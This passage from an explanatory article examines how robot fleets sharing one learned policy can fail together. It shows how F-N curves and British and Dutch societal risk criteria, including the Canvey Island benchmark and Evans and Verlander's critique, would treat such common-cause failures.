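# Fleet-wide correlated robot failures and societal risk criteria such as F-N curves

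## Why copies fail together, and how an F-N curve shows it

In a correlated robot failure, many robots fail from the same cause, whereas ordinary breakdowns affect one machine at a time. The possibility matters more as robots come to run learned policies, which are trained neural networks that turn sensor readings, such as camera images and joint positions, into actions. Regulators of chemical sites, dikes, reactors and aircraft had to judge rare events that harm many people long before anyone built such robots. Some of them use the frequency-number (F-N) curve, a graph of how often accidents kill N or more people. It remains an open question how a safety target for robots should treat a software fault that every machine shares.

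The developer trains the network on the developer's computers, which produces a file of numbers called weights, and then copies that file to every robot, usually over the internet. A fleet here means all the robots that run the same software version, whoever owns them, so robots in a Rotterdam warehouse and an Osaka hospital can belong to one fleet. Careful developers use a staged rollout, releasing a version to a small part of the fleet first and to the rest only after it has run without trouble. Once the rollout ends, though, every robot has the same weights.

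The policy is a function that maps sensor readings s to an action a = π_θ(s), where the weights θ are identical in every copy. Ten thousand robots that receive the same s compute the same a, and if a is a mistake, all ten thousand make it. In practice no two robots receive exactly the same readings, but a network's errors tend to cover a range of similar inputs, such as images of low sun on a glass door. Some policies also choose their actions partly at random. Given the same readings, copies of such a policy are equally likely to make a mistake, but some may make it while others don't. This weakens the correlation without removing it.

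### Three kinds of shared failure

A defect present in every copy is a shared fault even before anything triggers it. The harm it does depends a good deal on the trigger.

Sometimes the trigger reaches every robot at the same moment. The software might mishandle a particular date, or the operator's server might send out a corrupted message. All the robots then malfunction within minutes of each other, too quickly for anyone to learn from the first injury.

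With a scattered trigger, the fault lies dormant until a robot meets a particular input, which happens to different robots at different times and places. One might drive into a glass door in March and another in May. Each accident looks isolated until an investigator connects them. The toll depends on how quickly that happens, because the operator can withdraw the version as soon as somebody understands the cause.

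A fleet can also fail together when its policy has no defect. Robots often depend on a shared service, such as a mobile network, a map server or a team of remote operators. If that service fails, each robot enters its minimal risk condition, which is the state, usually a stop, for an automated vehicle that cannot continue safely. Stopping can be safe for each vehicle, but several hundred stopped at once can endanger people elsewhere in the city, for example by blocking an ambulance.

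Reliability engineers call all of these common-cause failures. They use the beta factor to measure the share of a component's failures that affect all its identical copies together.

### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills one particular person. Haugen and Rausand, in *How to measure Risk?*, estimate it from past records by dividing the number of deaths by the number of person-years of exposure. Planners around chemical plants prefer a version tied to a place. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (2009) describes it as the risk to somebody who stays at one spot, unprotected, all the time. This version suits a storage tank, which does not move, better than a delivery robot, so the risk to a particular person is the more natural measure for robots.

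If n people each face the same individual risk, the expected number of deaths per year is n times that risk. *Safety Standards*, part of TU Delft's online engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a death through technical failure. If the maker sells 1,000 of them, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year. If it sells 10 million, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, although no owner's risk has changed. *Safety Standards* suggests that society may reject the second situation even where individuals would accept the car.

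The example concerns only scale, since those 100 deaths could come one at a time on 100 different days. Societal risk, as F-N curves use the term, is the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one harms. Expected deaths per year cannot express that relation because, as the Danish Environmental Protection Agency notes, the figure is the same whether the losses come from many small accidents or a few large ones.

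### Building an F-N curve

TU Delft's *Risk Curve* builds a curve from a system with just two possible accidents.

| Accident | Deaths | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The curve is easiest to construct by starting with the worst accident. No accident kills more than 100 people, so F is zero beyond N = 100. Only accident 2 kills 11 or more, so F is 0.001 per year from N = 100 down to N = 11. Both accidents kill at least 10, so from N = 10 down to N = 1, F is the sum of their frequencies, 0.011 per year. The curve descends in steps from left to right. Analysts draw it with logarithmic scales on both axes because death tolls and frequencies each span several powers of ten. A regulator can add a criterion line to the same plot, above which it treats the risk as too high.

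The expected number of deaths per year is the area under the staircase when it is plotted on linear axes. Here that is 10 × 0.011 plus 90 × 0.001, or 0.2, which matches the last column of the table. This holds for any F-N curve because an accident with n deaths counts once in each of F(1) through F(n), so adding F over every value of N counts each death exactly once.

Real assessments have more steps and smaller numbers. In the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's sample curve for a hazardous plant, the rightmost step represents an accident that kills about 400 people and is expected once in a billion years. The next step represents one that kills about 200 and is three times as frequent. The curve's value at N = 200 is the sum of the two frequencies, or four in a billion years.

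### Two fleets with the same expected deaths

Two imaginary fleets have 10,000 robots each. In fleet A, each robot independently has a one in a million chance per year of killing one person. In fleet B, the robots never kill anyone separately, but a shared fault acts once in 1,000 years and kills 10 people on average. Both fleets have 0.01 expected deaths a year. If a million people live and work among the robots and share the danger equally, each person's individual risk is one in 100 million per year with either fleet.

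Fleet A's curve is a single point because its fatal accidents happen at a rate of 0.01 per year and none kills more than one person.

Fleet B needs one further assumption, because an average of 10 deaths doesn't determine how the number of deaths varies. Pattenden (2011), in *Societal Risk Assessment*, set out the method that is standard in work on stores of military explosives. He gives each exposed person the same independent chance of dying in an explosion, so the number of deaths follows a binomial distribution. He then multiplies that distribution by the explosion's yearly frequency and adds up the results for all possible explosions. For fleet B, we assume that when the fault acts, each of the 10,000 robots has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person. This gives the following curves.

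| N | Fleet A: yearly frequency of N or more deaths | Fleet B: yearly frequency of N or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.00097 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00054 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.00008 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.0000035 |

Fleet B's curve starts ten times lower than fleet A's, stays almost flat until about N = 5, and then drops steeply. Fleet A will probably kill somebody within a century or so, while fleet B will probably run for centuries without a death, so we can learn very little about fleet B's risk from its record. In fleet A, two separate deaths would happen in the same year by chance only about once in 20,000 years, and ten in one year is practically impossible.

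The right-hand end of fleet B's curve is sensitive to how the death toll varies around its average. Suppose the fault is equally likely to act in a busy hour, when it kills 19 people on average, or in a quiet one, when it kills one. The overall average is still 10, but accidents with 20 or more deaths now happen about once in 4,600 years instead of once in 290,000. Pattenden found a similar effect with explosives. When he replaced the actual hours at which people were present with an average fraction of the day, the calculated frequencies for people living nearby came out too high, because most of them were away during the dangerous daytime work. To draw an F-N curve, the analyst therefore needs to know who is near the machines when the fault acts, as well as the average toll.

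The difference between the fleets also appears in how much the yearly toll varies. The standard deviation of deaths per year is 0.1 for fleet A and about 0.33 for fleet B. TU Delft compares a similar pair, one system that kills one person with a chance of 0.01 a year and another that kills 100 with a chance of 0.0001. The expected deaths are equal, and the standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1.0. (The textbook prints 0.1000 for the second, because its formula multiplies by the number of deaths where it should multiply by the square of that number.)

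Fleets A and B are extremes, with what reactor engineers call beta factors of zero and one, respectively. A real fleet would have both independent failures and failures with a shared cause. Failures that share a cause but are scattered across places and times are harder to classify. If one fault kills ten people in ten cities over three months, an analyst can plot ten accidents with one death each, which makes the fleet look like A, or count the fault as the event and plot one accident with ten deaths, which makes it look like B. The F-N method does not specify which is right. The problem hardly arises for chemical plants, since an explosion happens in one place at one time.

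### Deaths per accident on road, rail and air

Trains, cars and aircraft already differ in this way. In *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (2020), Andrew Evans, a transport safety statistician at Imperial College London, lists 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns between 1967 and 2019, with 321 deaths. Adding up his counts from the worst accident downwards gives an F-N curve based on real accidents.

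| N | Accidents with N or more deaths | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 44 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 49 | 1 | 0.02 |

Two thirds of the accidents killed one or two people, but the three worst killed 115 in total, more than a third of all deaths. The frequencies are averages over 53 years in which the railway became much safer. Evans puts the rate for 2019 at 0.17 fatal accidents a year, about a ninth of the 53-year average. He found no significant trend in the number of deaths per accident, which averages 3.96, so a curve for 2019 would have roughly the same shape but sit lower on the graph.

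Collisions between trains and road vehicles, which Evans counts separately, have a mean of only 1.39 deaths, because most of the dead were in the road vehicle and a car holds few people. The same limit applies to ordinary road accidents, whose F-N curve starts very high and falls quickly. Air transport is the opposite case, since one crash can kill everyone on board. The British Health and Safety Executive's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* compares all three on the same axes for 1967 to 2001.

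Yearly totals show the contrast too. According to figures in Hansard (2001), the record of the British Parliament, deaths on trains rose from 6 in 1974 to 57 in 1975, while road deaths fell from 6,883 to 6,366. One crash, at Moorgate on the London Underground, killed 43 people in 1975. No single road accident could have changed the road total noticeably. The European Transport Safety Council's *Assessing Risk and Setting Targets in Transport Safety Programmes* (2003) gives about 40,800 road deaths in the European Union in 2000, compared with an average of about 140 deaths a year on commercial flights within it. The loss of one full airliner could double the number of air deaths in a typical year.

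### How independent are human drivers?

Train drivers mostly err separately, as the usual contrast between robots and people assumes. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, observes that passing a red signal is very rare for any one driver but fairly common across a large railway. Such errors caused 61 of the 167 fatal train collisions and derailments with a known cause in the EU, Norway and Switzerland between 1990 and 2010. One driver's lapse does not make a colleague elsewhere miss a signal, so these errors follow the pattern of fleet A.

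Drivers' accidents can also have common causes. Ice and fog affect everyone on the same road, drinking peaks on certain nights, and a badly designed junction can lead to one accident after another. The road death totals in Hansard show some sign of this. If every road death were an independent event, chance would typically make two successive years differ by about 115 deaths. Between 1974 and 1975 the difference was 517, so something must have shifted the risk for many drivers together, whether the amount of traffic, its speed or something else. Evidence from the railways is weaker. Evans fitted his trends with a Poisson model, which assumes independent events, and some of the series varied more than the model allows. But several of those series count deaths instead of accidents, and accidents with several deaths add variation even if the accidents are independent.

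Copies of a policy differ from human drivers in how much a shared cause changes their odds of crashing. Suppose 10,000 drivers each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing on a dry morning, and ice, on one morning in ten, multiplies that chance by five. The expected number of crashes rises from 0.1 on a dry morning to 0.5 on an icy one, and the correlation between any two drivers' crashes is about 0.00001. If 10,000 robots have the same average crash rate, but every crash comes from one fault that acts on all of them at once, the correlation is 1. All 10,000 then crash together on one morning in about 71,000, on average, and none crash on the other mornings.

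## The British criterion: from Canvey Island to 50 deaths in 5,000 years

The idea of a criterion line comes from the nuclear industry. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a safety engineer at the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, proposed a new way to decide how close to a town a reactor could stand. Regulators at the time divided accidents into credible ones, which a design had to withstand, and incredible ones, which designers could ignore. Farmer thought the division arbitrary. He wanted engineers to estimate the frequency of every accident they could think of and how much radioactive iodine it would release, then plot the results on a graph. A line sloped down the graph, so that the larger the release, the rarer the accident had to be. Farmer measured iodine instead of deaths and judged accidents one at a time, whereas an F-N curve adds their frequencies together. Even so, British regulators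 later applied much the same reasoning to chemical plants.

### Canvey Island

Canvey Island is in the Thames estuary, east of London. In the 1970s oil, gas and chemical installations stretched nine miles from there to Stanford-le-Hope, and planners had already permitted another refinery. After a public inquiry into whether to revoke that permission, two ministers asked in 1976 for a study of the risks in the area, as Hansard for 20 June 1978 records. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gave the calculations to the Safety and Reliability Directorate, a branch of the Atomic Energy Authority, where Farmer worked. According to the textbook *Lees' Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, the resulting study is the most comprehensive hazard assessment of non-nuclear installations in the United Kingdom.

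HSE published the study in June 1978. In a Commons debate that August, the local MP accused ministers of taking reckless risks with his constituents' safety and said the study showed that the existing dangers were unacceptable. HSE produced a second report in 1981 to cover the changes since the first. After the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

Ten years later, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances turned that political judgement into a numerical limit for the risk from moving hazardous goods by road, by rail and through ports. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) explains how the committee derived it. The committee started with a point from the second Canvey report that ministers had in effect accepted, 500 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year. It drew a line of slope -1 through that point, C(n)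 = 0.1/n, and used the line as a benchmark for other ports. The slope reflects a decision to make no special adjustment for large accidents.

The committee also had to decide whether a busier port should be allowed more risk, a question that also applies to a growing robot fleet. Its limit line was the same for every port, regardless of traffic. It also set a lower "scrutiny level", calculated by multiplying Canvey's risk per tonne of dangerous goods by the port's own tonnage. A port with a tenth of Canvey's tonnage would therefore get a special study if its risk reached a tenth of Canvey's, even though that risk was far below the limit. The committee scaled the same figure to Britain's total tonnage, but couldn't decide whether the result amounted to a national limit.

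### The 2001 criterion

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the Canvey judgement to major industrial sites in general. HSE proposes that an accident causing "the death of 50 people or more in a single event" is "intolerable if the frequency is estimated to be more than one in five thousand" per year. HSE would normally rule out an activity with an intolerable risk unless the operator could reduce the risk. Below the limit, the operator must still make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. The document also sets limits for individual risk of 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, although HSE says these rarely make a difference in practice.

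The frequency is the same as the committee's, but the number of deaths is 50 instead of 500. On a line of slope -1, that makes the limit ten times stricter. The 500 does not seem to be a misprint, because the 1992 document also plots an offshore platform with 100 people aboard at a frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year, which lies exactly on the line 0.1/n. HSE cites Canvey as the basis in both documents and gives no reason for the change. One possible reason is that the Canvey figure covered several companies' installations together, whereas the 2001 criterion applies to each "single major industrial activity".

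HSE defines this as an activity whose risk it assesses as a whole. Its examples are all the chemical plant and storage that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, and a railway line that carries dangerous goods. Since a pipeline can run for hundreds of miles, a regulator could by analogy treat one company's robots as a single activity even if they worked in many cities. A fleet with several owners would fit the definition less well. The deaths must also occur in a single event, so the criterion would cover a fault that killed 50 people at once but not one that killed 50 people in separate accidents over a year.

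The criterion is a guideline, not law, and HSE says it is "to be interpreted with commonsense". The document that contains it explains HSE's own decisions and does not instruct companies. The criterion rests mainly on precedent. Parliament debated the risk at Canvey, ministers accepted it, and the committee on dangerous substances endorsed the limit. HSE concedes that F-N curves have drawbacks but considers them helpful "in the absence of much else". It also warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The risk ministers accepted from an established oil and gas complex is weak evidence of what they would tolerate from robots.

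### From a point to a line

A single point gives an assessor no criterion for accidents that kill 10 people, or 200. The 2001 document refers readers to another study for methods of extending it. Practitioners usually draw a line of slope -1 through the point, which gives C(n) = 0.01/n.

| Deaths, n | Highest tolerable frequency of n or more deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 per year |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 per year |
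| 50 | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 per year |

Only the row for 50 deaths comes from the 2001 criterion. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) takes the rest of the line from HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which was written for HSE staff. That guidance also used a slope of -1, so consultants and inspectors both extended the line this way. HSE has since withdrawn the guidance.

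Stanley and colleagues, who are safety consultants, use the line to set targets for individual accident scenarios. They add a lower line at a hundredth of the limit, below which the risk is broadly acceptable. For an existing site, they start midway between the two lines on the logarithmic scale, then divide by ten to leave room for other accidents. The target becomes 1 in 10,000 per year for a scenario that kills one person and 1 in 100,000 for one that kills ten. Dividing by ten assumes that a site has about ten comparable scenarios. The equivalent number for a learned policy would be hard to choose because nobody knows how many faults the policy contains.

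If a regulator treats each of the two imaginary fleets of 10,000 robots as one site, the fleet whose robots fail together surprisingly passes more easily, although both have 0.01 expected deaths a year. Fleet A, whose robots fail independently, has a frequency of 0.01 per year at n = 1, exactly the limit. Fleet B, whose robots all share one fault, comes closest to the line at n = 8, where its frequency of eight or more deaths is 0.00078 per year, about 62% of the permitted 0.00125.

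If the expected number of deaths is 0.01 per year or less, F(n) stays at or below the line 0.01/n, which has a slope of -1, however the deaths are grouped into accidents. This is because an F-N curve never rises from left to right, so F(n) is no larger than any of F(1) to F(n − 1). Therefore n × F(n) cannot exceed the sum F(1) + … + F(n), which cannot exceed the expected number of deaths per year. A regulator who wants a shared fault to count for more than independent failures with the same expected number of deaths needs a steeper line, such as the Dutch one with a slope of -2.

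### The sites above the limit

The Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations of 1999 allowed HSE to test the criterion on real sites. They require operators of the larger hazardous sites to report how likely a major accident is, how far its effects could reach and how many people it could harm. HSE used the reports to estimate societal risk around all COMAH sites, large and small. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use*, writes that about 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded the criterion. HSE's *Societal risk seminar* (2009) puts the number at about 55, from work done between 2001 and 2004. These initial estimates may have been too high. O'Donnell, who worked on the project at HSE, explains that HSE's planning assessments are cautious and have to assume that a site may hold all the hazardous material it has permission to store.

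HSE let the sites keep operating. In 2007 the government held a public consultation on whether planning decisions and on-site safety measures should take societal risk into account. The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot had made the question more urgent. The existing planning advice also had a gap, since HSE considered how many people a new development would bring but not how many already lived around the plant. A town could therefore grow towards a plant through a series of developments that each added little risk.

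Most respondents were in favour, and ministers agreed to work on a policy. Three local authorities volunteered for trials around seven hazardous sites, in which HSE calculated the societal risk for the present population and for the population expected under local plans. HSE intended to implement the policy in 2010 or 2011, but in 2018 Stanley and colleagues reported that the government had still not decided how, and that the chemical industry feared losing business to foreign competitors if the criteria were too strict.

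Meanwhile, HSE's instructions to its staff had made the criterion much weaker in practice. They described the region above the line as "uncomfortably high" rather than intolerable, and said that HSE would not force an operator to reduce a purely societal risk. Operators were to make improvements voluntarily where the cost was low or reasonable, and to wait for old plant to wear out before replacing it with something safer.

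### Evans and Verlander's objection

Andrew Evans, who compiled the railway accident figures, and the statistician Neville Verlander had already argued that criterion lines are the wrong tool. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that such lines can lead to unreasonable conclusions and are inconsistent. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, set out the argument in a short summary. It starts by expressing the test as a single number,

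v = max F(n)/C(n),

where the maximum is over all values of n. If v is 1, the curve just touches the line. If v is 2, the accident frequency at the worst point is twice what the regulator permits. Everything else about the curve is irrelevant to the verdict.

To see why that can be unreasonable, suppose the line is 0.01/n and a plant has one possible accident, which kills 10 people once in 1,000 years. The plant's curve touches the line at n = 10, so v is 1, and it has 0.01 expected deaths a year. Suppose a second plant's curve follows the line from one death to 1,000. Its v is also 1, but adding up F(n) gives about 0.075 expected deaths a year. The second plant will kill seven and a half times as many people on average, yet both get the same score on the test.

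The charge of inconsistency concerns how a regulator assesses two systems together. Evans and Verlander argue that if each system is just tolerable by itself, the pair should be just tolerable too. Each system has its own allowance C(n), so the allowance for the pair should be the sum of the two. Their example uses the criterion C(n) = 1/n.

| System | Accidents | Criterion | v |
|---|---|---|---|
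| 1 | 0.1 per year, 10 deaths each | 1/n | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 per year, 100 deaths each | 1/n | 1 |
| Both together | All of the above | 2/n | 0.55 |

At n = 10, both kinds of accident count towards the pair's frequency, which is 0.11 per year against a limit of 0.2, a ratio of 0.55. At n = 100, only the larger accidents count, and the frequency is 0.01 per year against a limit of 0.02, a ratio of 0.5. The pair is therefore well below its limit, although each system alone is at its own limit. The two systems reach their limits at different values of n, so at each of those values one system's unused allowance is available to the other.

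If both accident frequencies rise by half, each system scores 1.5 and fails, but the pair scores 0.825 and passes, which is more troubling. A regulator could instead refuse to add the allowances and hold the pair to 1/n. Even at the original accident frequencies, the pair would then score 1.1 and fail. The verdict therefore depends on where somebody draws the boundary of a system. A chemical works usually has a fence to mark that boundary, but a company with delivery robots and warehouse robots could present them as one system or two, and might choose whichever gave the better score.

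Evans and Verlander would instead have regulators minimise expected disutility, where disutility measures how bad an outcome is. If u(n) is the disutility of an accident with n deaths and f(n) is the yearly frequency of accidents with exactly n deaths, expected disutility is the sum of f(n) × u(n) over all n. In the simplest version, u(n) = n and the sum is the expected number of deaths a year. Both systems in the example then have one expected death a year. With a limit of one each, the pair has two expected deaths against a limit of two and is just tolerable, as it should be. Because the rule counts every accident, it also distinguishes the plant with 0.01 expected deaths from the one with 0.075.

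Regulators who think that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death can choose a disutility function u(n) that grows faster than the number of deaths n, such as n^1.5. That creates a different difficulty, which O'Donnell calls "salami slicing". Suppose a new housing estate would put 100 more people in the path of an explosion. One accident that kills all 100 has a disutility of 1,000. If the developer splits the estate into ten applications of ten people each and the planners assess them separately, each has a disutility of about 32, for a total of only 316. The rule works only if everyone agrees on what counts as one accident, which is unclear when a shared fault is triggered at scattered times or places. Setting u(n) = n removes the ambiguity, but then a shared fault is no worse than independent failures that kill the same number of people on average.

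Those who keep the lines mostly defend them as a way to sort sites before a closer look. O'Donnell lists no significant disadvantage of F-N curves and cites I. L. Hirst's 1998 reply to Evans and Verlander. A curve also distinguishes frequent small accidents from rare large ones, which a single expected value cannot do. O'Donnell's project used three lines to divide the graph into four bands, from broadly acceptable to intolerable, and a site's band was only the starting point for advice. This fairly answers the complaint that the test ignores most of the curve, since the assessors go on to examine the rest. It does not resolve the inconsistency, because the choice of boundary still affects a site's band.

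### What HSE uses now

Before HSE withdrew its instructions to staff, it had moved them some way towards the expected-value approach. It told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths when judging how much an operator had to do, because research had cast doubt on giving large accidents extra mathematical weight. The upper boundary was 75,000, evidently in deaths per million years, or 0.075 deaths a year. This is the total for a curve that follows the line from one death to 1,000. The change favours sites whose risk is concentrated in a single large accident. A plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people has 0.05 expected deaths a year. That is within the boundary, but the chance of the accident is five times what the 2001 criterion allows.

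For new buildings near hazardous sites, HSE mainly uses individual risk. It explained in 2001 that refusing a development costs little compared with altering an existing plant or town. It advises against most significant housing where the individual risk exceeds 10 in a million per year, does not object below 1 in a million, and looks more closely at the cases in between. A supermarket's customers each spend so little time there that their individual risk is tiny, but an accident could kill many of them. In its 1992 document, HSE therefore used a rule of thumb that treats a shop with 100 customers at its busiest as equivalent to ten houses.

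For the plants themselves, a new guideline is to replace some of the informal practice. It is being drafted by members of the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum, which brings together companies and regulators. Neilson, who heads HSE's work on major hazard risk assessment, and Nicholls stress in *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH* (2025) that companies have often mistaken the 2001 document for guidance to industry. Under the draft procedure, an operator nevertheless combines all its accident scenarios into one F-N curve and checks it against HSE's criteria. It must also consider serious injuries, which many assessments have left out. CATCH (2025), an industry network, invited comments on the draft until 27 February 2026. The Tank Storage Association's *Insight Magazine Issue 26* (2026) reported that the drafters were revising it and aimed to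 publish in the second quarter of the year.

The procedure addresses any extra concern about large accidents after an operator has met the criteria. The operator then compares the cost of each further safety measure with its benefit and applies a factor for aversion to large accidents. An HSE circular, *COMAH Safety Reports*, similarly tells inspectors to consider that many people could die at once when they judge whether a measure costs too much. The withdrawn instructions valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested upper limit of 10 for the ratio of cost to benefit. At that ratio, an operator would have to pay for a measure costing up to £16.5 million per death it was expected to prevent. Applied to robots, this approach would leave the limit on accident frequency unchanged and require the operator to spend more on preventing shared faults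 than on preventing independent failures.

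## The Dutch criterion and its assumption of independent sites

The Dutch criterion line for a hazardous installation, such as a chemical plant or a filling station for liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), is C(n) = 0.001/n². The line has a slope of -2, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer.

| Deaths, n | Dutch line, 0.001/n² | British line, 0.01/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 1,000 per year |
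| 100 | 1 in 10 million per year | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 100,000 per year |

The Dutch figures come from the province of South Holland's guide for planners, *Handreiking externe veiligheid ter verduidelijking en als handvat bij artikel 7.18* (2024). For roads, railways, waterways and pipelines that carry dangerous substances, the line is ten times higher and applies to each kilometre of route.

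The steeper Dutch line gives different results for the two imaginary fleets of 10,000 robots. Fleet B, whose robots share one fault, came to 62% of the British limit, but its frequency of accidents with ten or more deaths is 0.00054 per year, 54 times what the Dutch line permits. The Dutch criterion does not apply to Fleet A, whose robots fail independently, because Dutch law counts only accidents that kill at least ten people.

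### A reference value

Dutch law calls societal risk "group risk" and has never set a binding limit for it. In 1993 the environment minister defined the line as a value for authorities to weigh when deciding whether a development is acceptable. The decree on external safety, Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), kept that arrangement. It set a binding limit of one in a million per year for individual risk at homes, schools and hospitals, but for group risk it required only that the authority give its reasons and report the number of people near the installation and the calculated group risk.

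An authority could therefore approve a plant above the line if it explained why, and it also had to justify approving a plant below the line. *The Use of Individual and Societal Risk Criteria Within the Dutch Flood Safety Policy* (Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant, 2011) adds that court rulings gradually defined what counts as a proper justification. South Holland's planners summarise how a plant compares with the line by the largest ratio of its F-N curve to the line, the number v that Evans and Verlander criticised.

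The government developed the line for LPG filling stations and later applied it to every site covered by the European directive on major accidents. Jonkman and colleagues point out that the same line now applies to a filling station and a refinery, although reducing the risk may cost far more at one than at the other.

The slope is also hard to justify. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency gives two reasons for a slope steeper than -1. A large accident can overwhelm the emergency services, so more of the injured die, and it can kill so many people in one neighbourhood that the community struggles to recover. The agency finds that neither reason leads to a slope of exactly -2, and suggests that -1 would do for accidents with up to about three to five deaths. Both reasons also assume that the deaths occur in one place, whereas ten deaths in ten cities would not overload any city's emergency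 services.

### From a national rule to a line for one site

The Technical Advisory Committee for Water Defences (TAW), which worked on Dutch flood protection standards, started from the whole country instead of the single site. Its reasoning was that many local developments could add up to a situation that society would reject. TU Delft sets out the committee's rule, which the Delft engineer J. K. Vrijling and colleagues developed further in the 1990s:

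E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β

- N is the number of people in the country whom one kind of activity kills in a year. E(N) is its expected value and σ(N) its standard deviation.
- k is the risk aversion index, with a proposed value of 3. A higher k counts more heavily against activities that kill nobody in most years and many people in a few.
- β is a policy factor that depends on how voluntary the risk is and who benefits from it. TU Delft lists 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for living behind a dike and 0.01 for living near a factory.

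The committee based its approach on accident statistics, on the theory that they show which risks a society accepts. The theory is open to doubt, because people also live with risks they do not know about or cannot avoid.

To get from the national rule to a line for one site, suppose that N_A sites each have a chance p per year of an accident that kills exactly n people. One site's expected toll is pn deaths a year. The variance of its toll is p(1 − p)n², or nearly pn² when p is small, so the standard deviation is about n√p. If the sites are independent, their variances add up to N_A × pn², and the national standard deviation is n√(N_A p). For rare accidents the expected toll is small enough to ignore, which leaves

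kn√(N_A p) ≤ 100β.

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

p ≤ C/n², where C = (100β / (k√N_A))².

Here p is the frequency of an accident with n deaths, so the formula describes a criterion line with a slope of -2. With β = 0.03, k = 3 and N_A = 1,000, the constant is (3/94.9)², or 0.001, which gives the Dutch line.

The derivation thus supports a slope of -2 only if one already accepts the standard deviation as the right measure of how bad an exceptional year could be. Ignoring the expected toll makes little difference. If 1,000 sites are all at the limit for accidents with ten deaths, the expected national toll is 0.1 deaths a year, while kσ is 3.

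Other parts of the derivation are less secure. TU Delft's own value of β for living near a factory is 0.01, which would make C about 0.00011, nine times stricter than the actual line. Reproducing the line requires a β of 0.03. The line began with LPG stations, so the formula is better understood as a set of assumptions that would justify the line than as the line's origin. The derivation also gives each site only one possible accident. If each site's curve instead followed the line from 10 deaths to 1,000, the variance of its death toll would be ten times larger. A thousand such sites would bring E(N) + kσ(N) to about 9.7, more than three times the permitted 3.

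In the formula, C also halves when the number of independent sites doubles, but the actual criterion keeps C at 0.001 however many installations the country has.

### How correlation tightens the limit

The derivation uses independence only once, to add the sites' variances, so the national standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of sites. A site with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing ten people has a standard deviation of 0.032 deaths per year. For a thousand such sites, the standard deviation is about 32 times larger, or 1.0, if they are independent. If they always had their accidents together, it would be a thousand times larger than for one site, or 32.

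The extension to correlated sites is our own calculation and not part of the Dutch derivation. If every pair of sites has the same correlation ρ, the national variance becomes

σ²(N) = N_A pn² × [1 + ρ(N_A − 1)].

The remaining steps are unchanged, so the constant for each site is

C_ρ = C / [1 + ρ(N_A − 1)].

For 1,000 sites that each have one possible accident, with ten deaths, the result is as follows.

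| Correlation, ρ | Other sites expected to have an accident in the same year | Limit is stricter by a factor of | Highest permitted frequency at each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none | 1 | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 200,000 per year |
| 0.01 | 10 | 11 | 1 in 1.1 million per year |
| 0.1 | 100 | 101 | 1 in 10 million per year |
| 1 | 999 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 million per year |

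The second column shows what the correlation means in practice. When accidents are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that, if one site has an accident, a second has one in the same year. Among 1,000 sites, even a correlation of 0.01 means that an accident at one site comes with accidents at ten others on average. Icy roads gave 10,000 drivers a correlation of about 0.00001, which would tighten the limit for 1,000 sites by only 1%.

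In the bottom row, the thousand sites behave like a single site whose accident kills 10,000 people. The national standard deviation is about 32 times what it would be if the sites were independent. Because the standard deviation depends on the square root of p, the permitted frequency has to fall by the square of that factor, or 1,000.

Correlation has no effect on expected deaths, so a regulator who looked only at the average toll would set the same limit in every row. Each site's own F-N curve is also the same whatever ρ is, so an inspector would have to examine the sites together to detect correlation. For chemical plants far apart, a correlation near zero is a reasonable assumption, although plants that use the same valve or control program share its defects.

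### Dikes that fail in the same storm

The Netherlands has about 100 dike rings, which are low-lying areas surrounded by flood defences and high ground. In a worked example, TU Delft applies the same formula to them with β = 0.1, k = 3 and N_A = 100, and gets C = 0.11. The example treats the rings as independent sites, but one storm can flood several of them. In 1953 a single flood broke through the dikes in about 140 places, across roughly ten of today's dike rings.

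Jonkman and colleagues estimated societal risk from flooding for the whole country. Detailed F-N curves existed for only three areas, so the researchers used a simple formula for the rest:

F(n) = P × e^(−n/μ)

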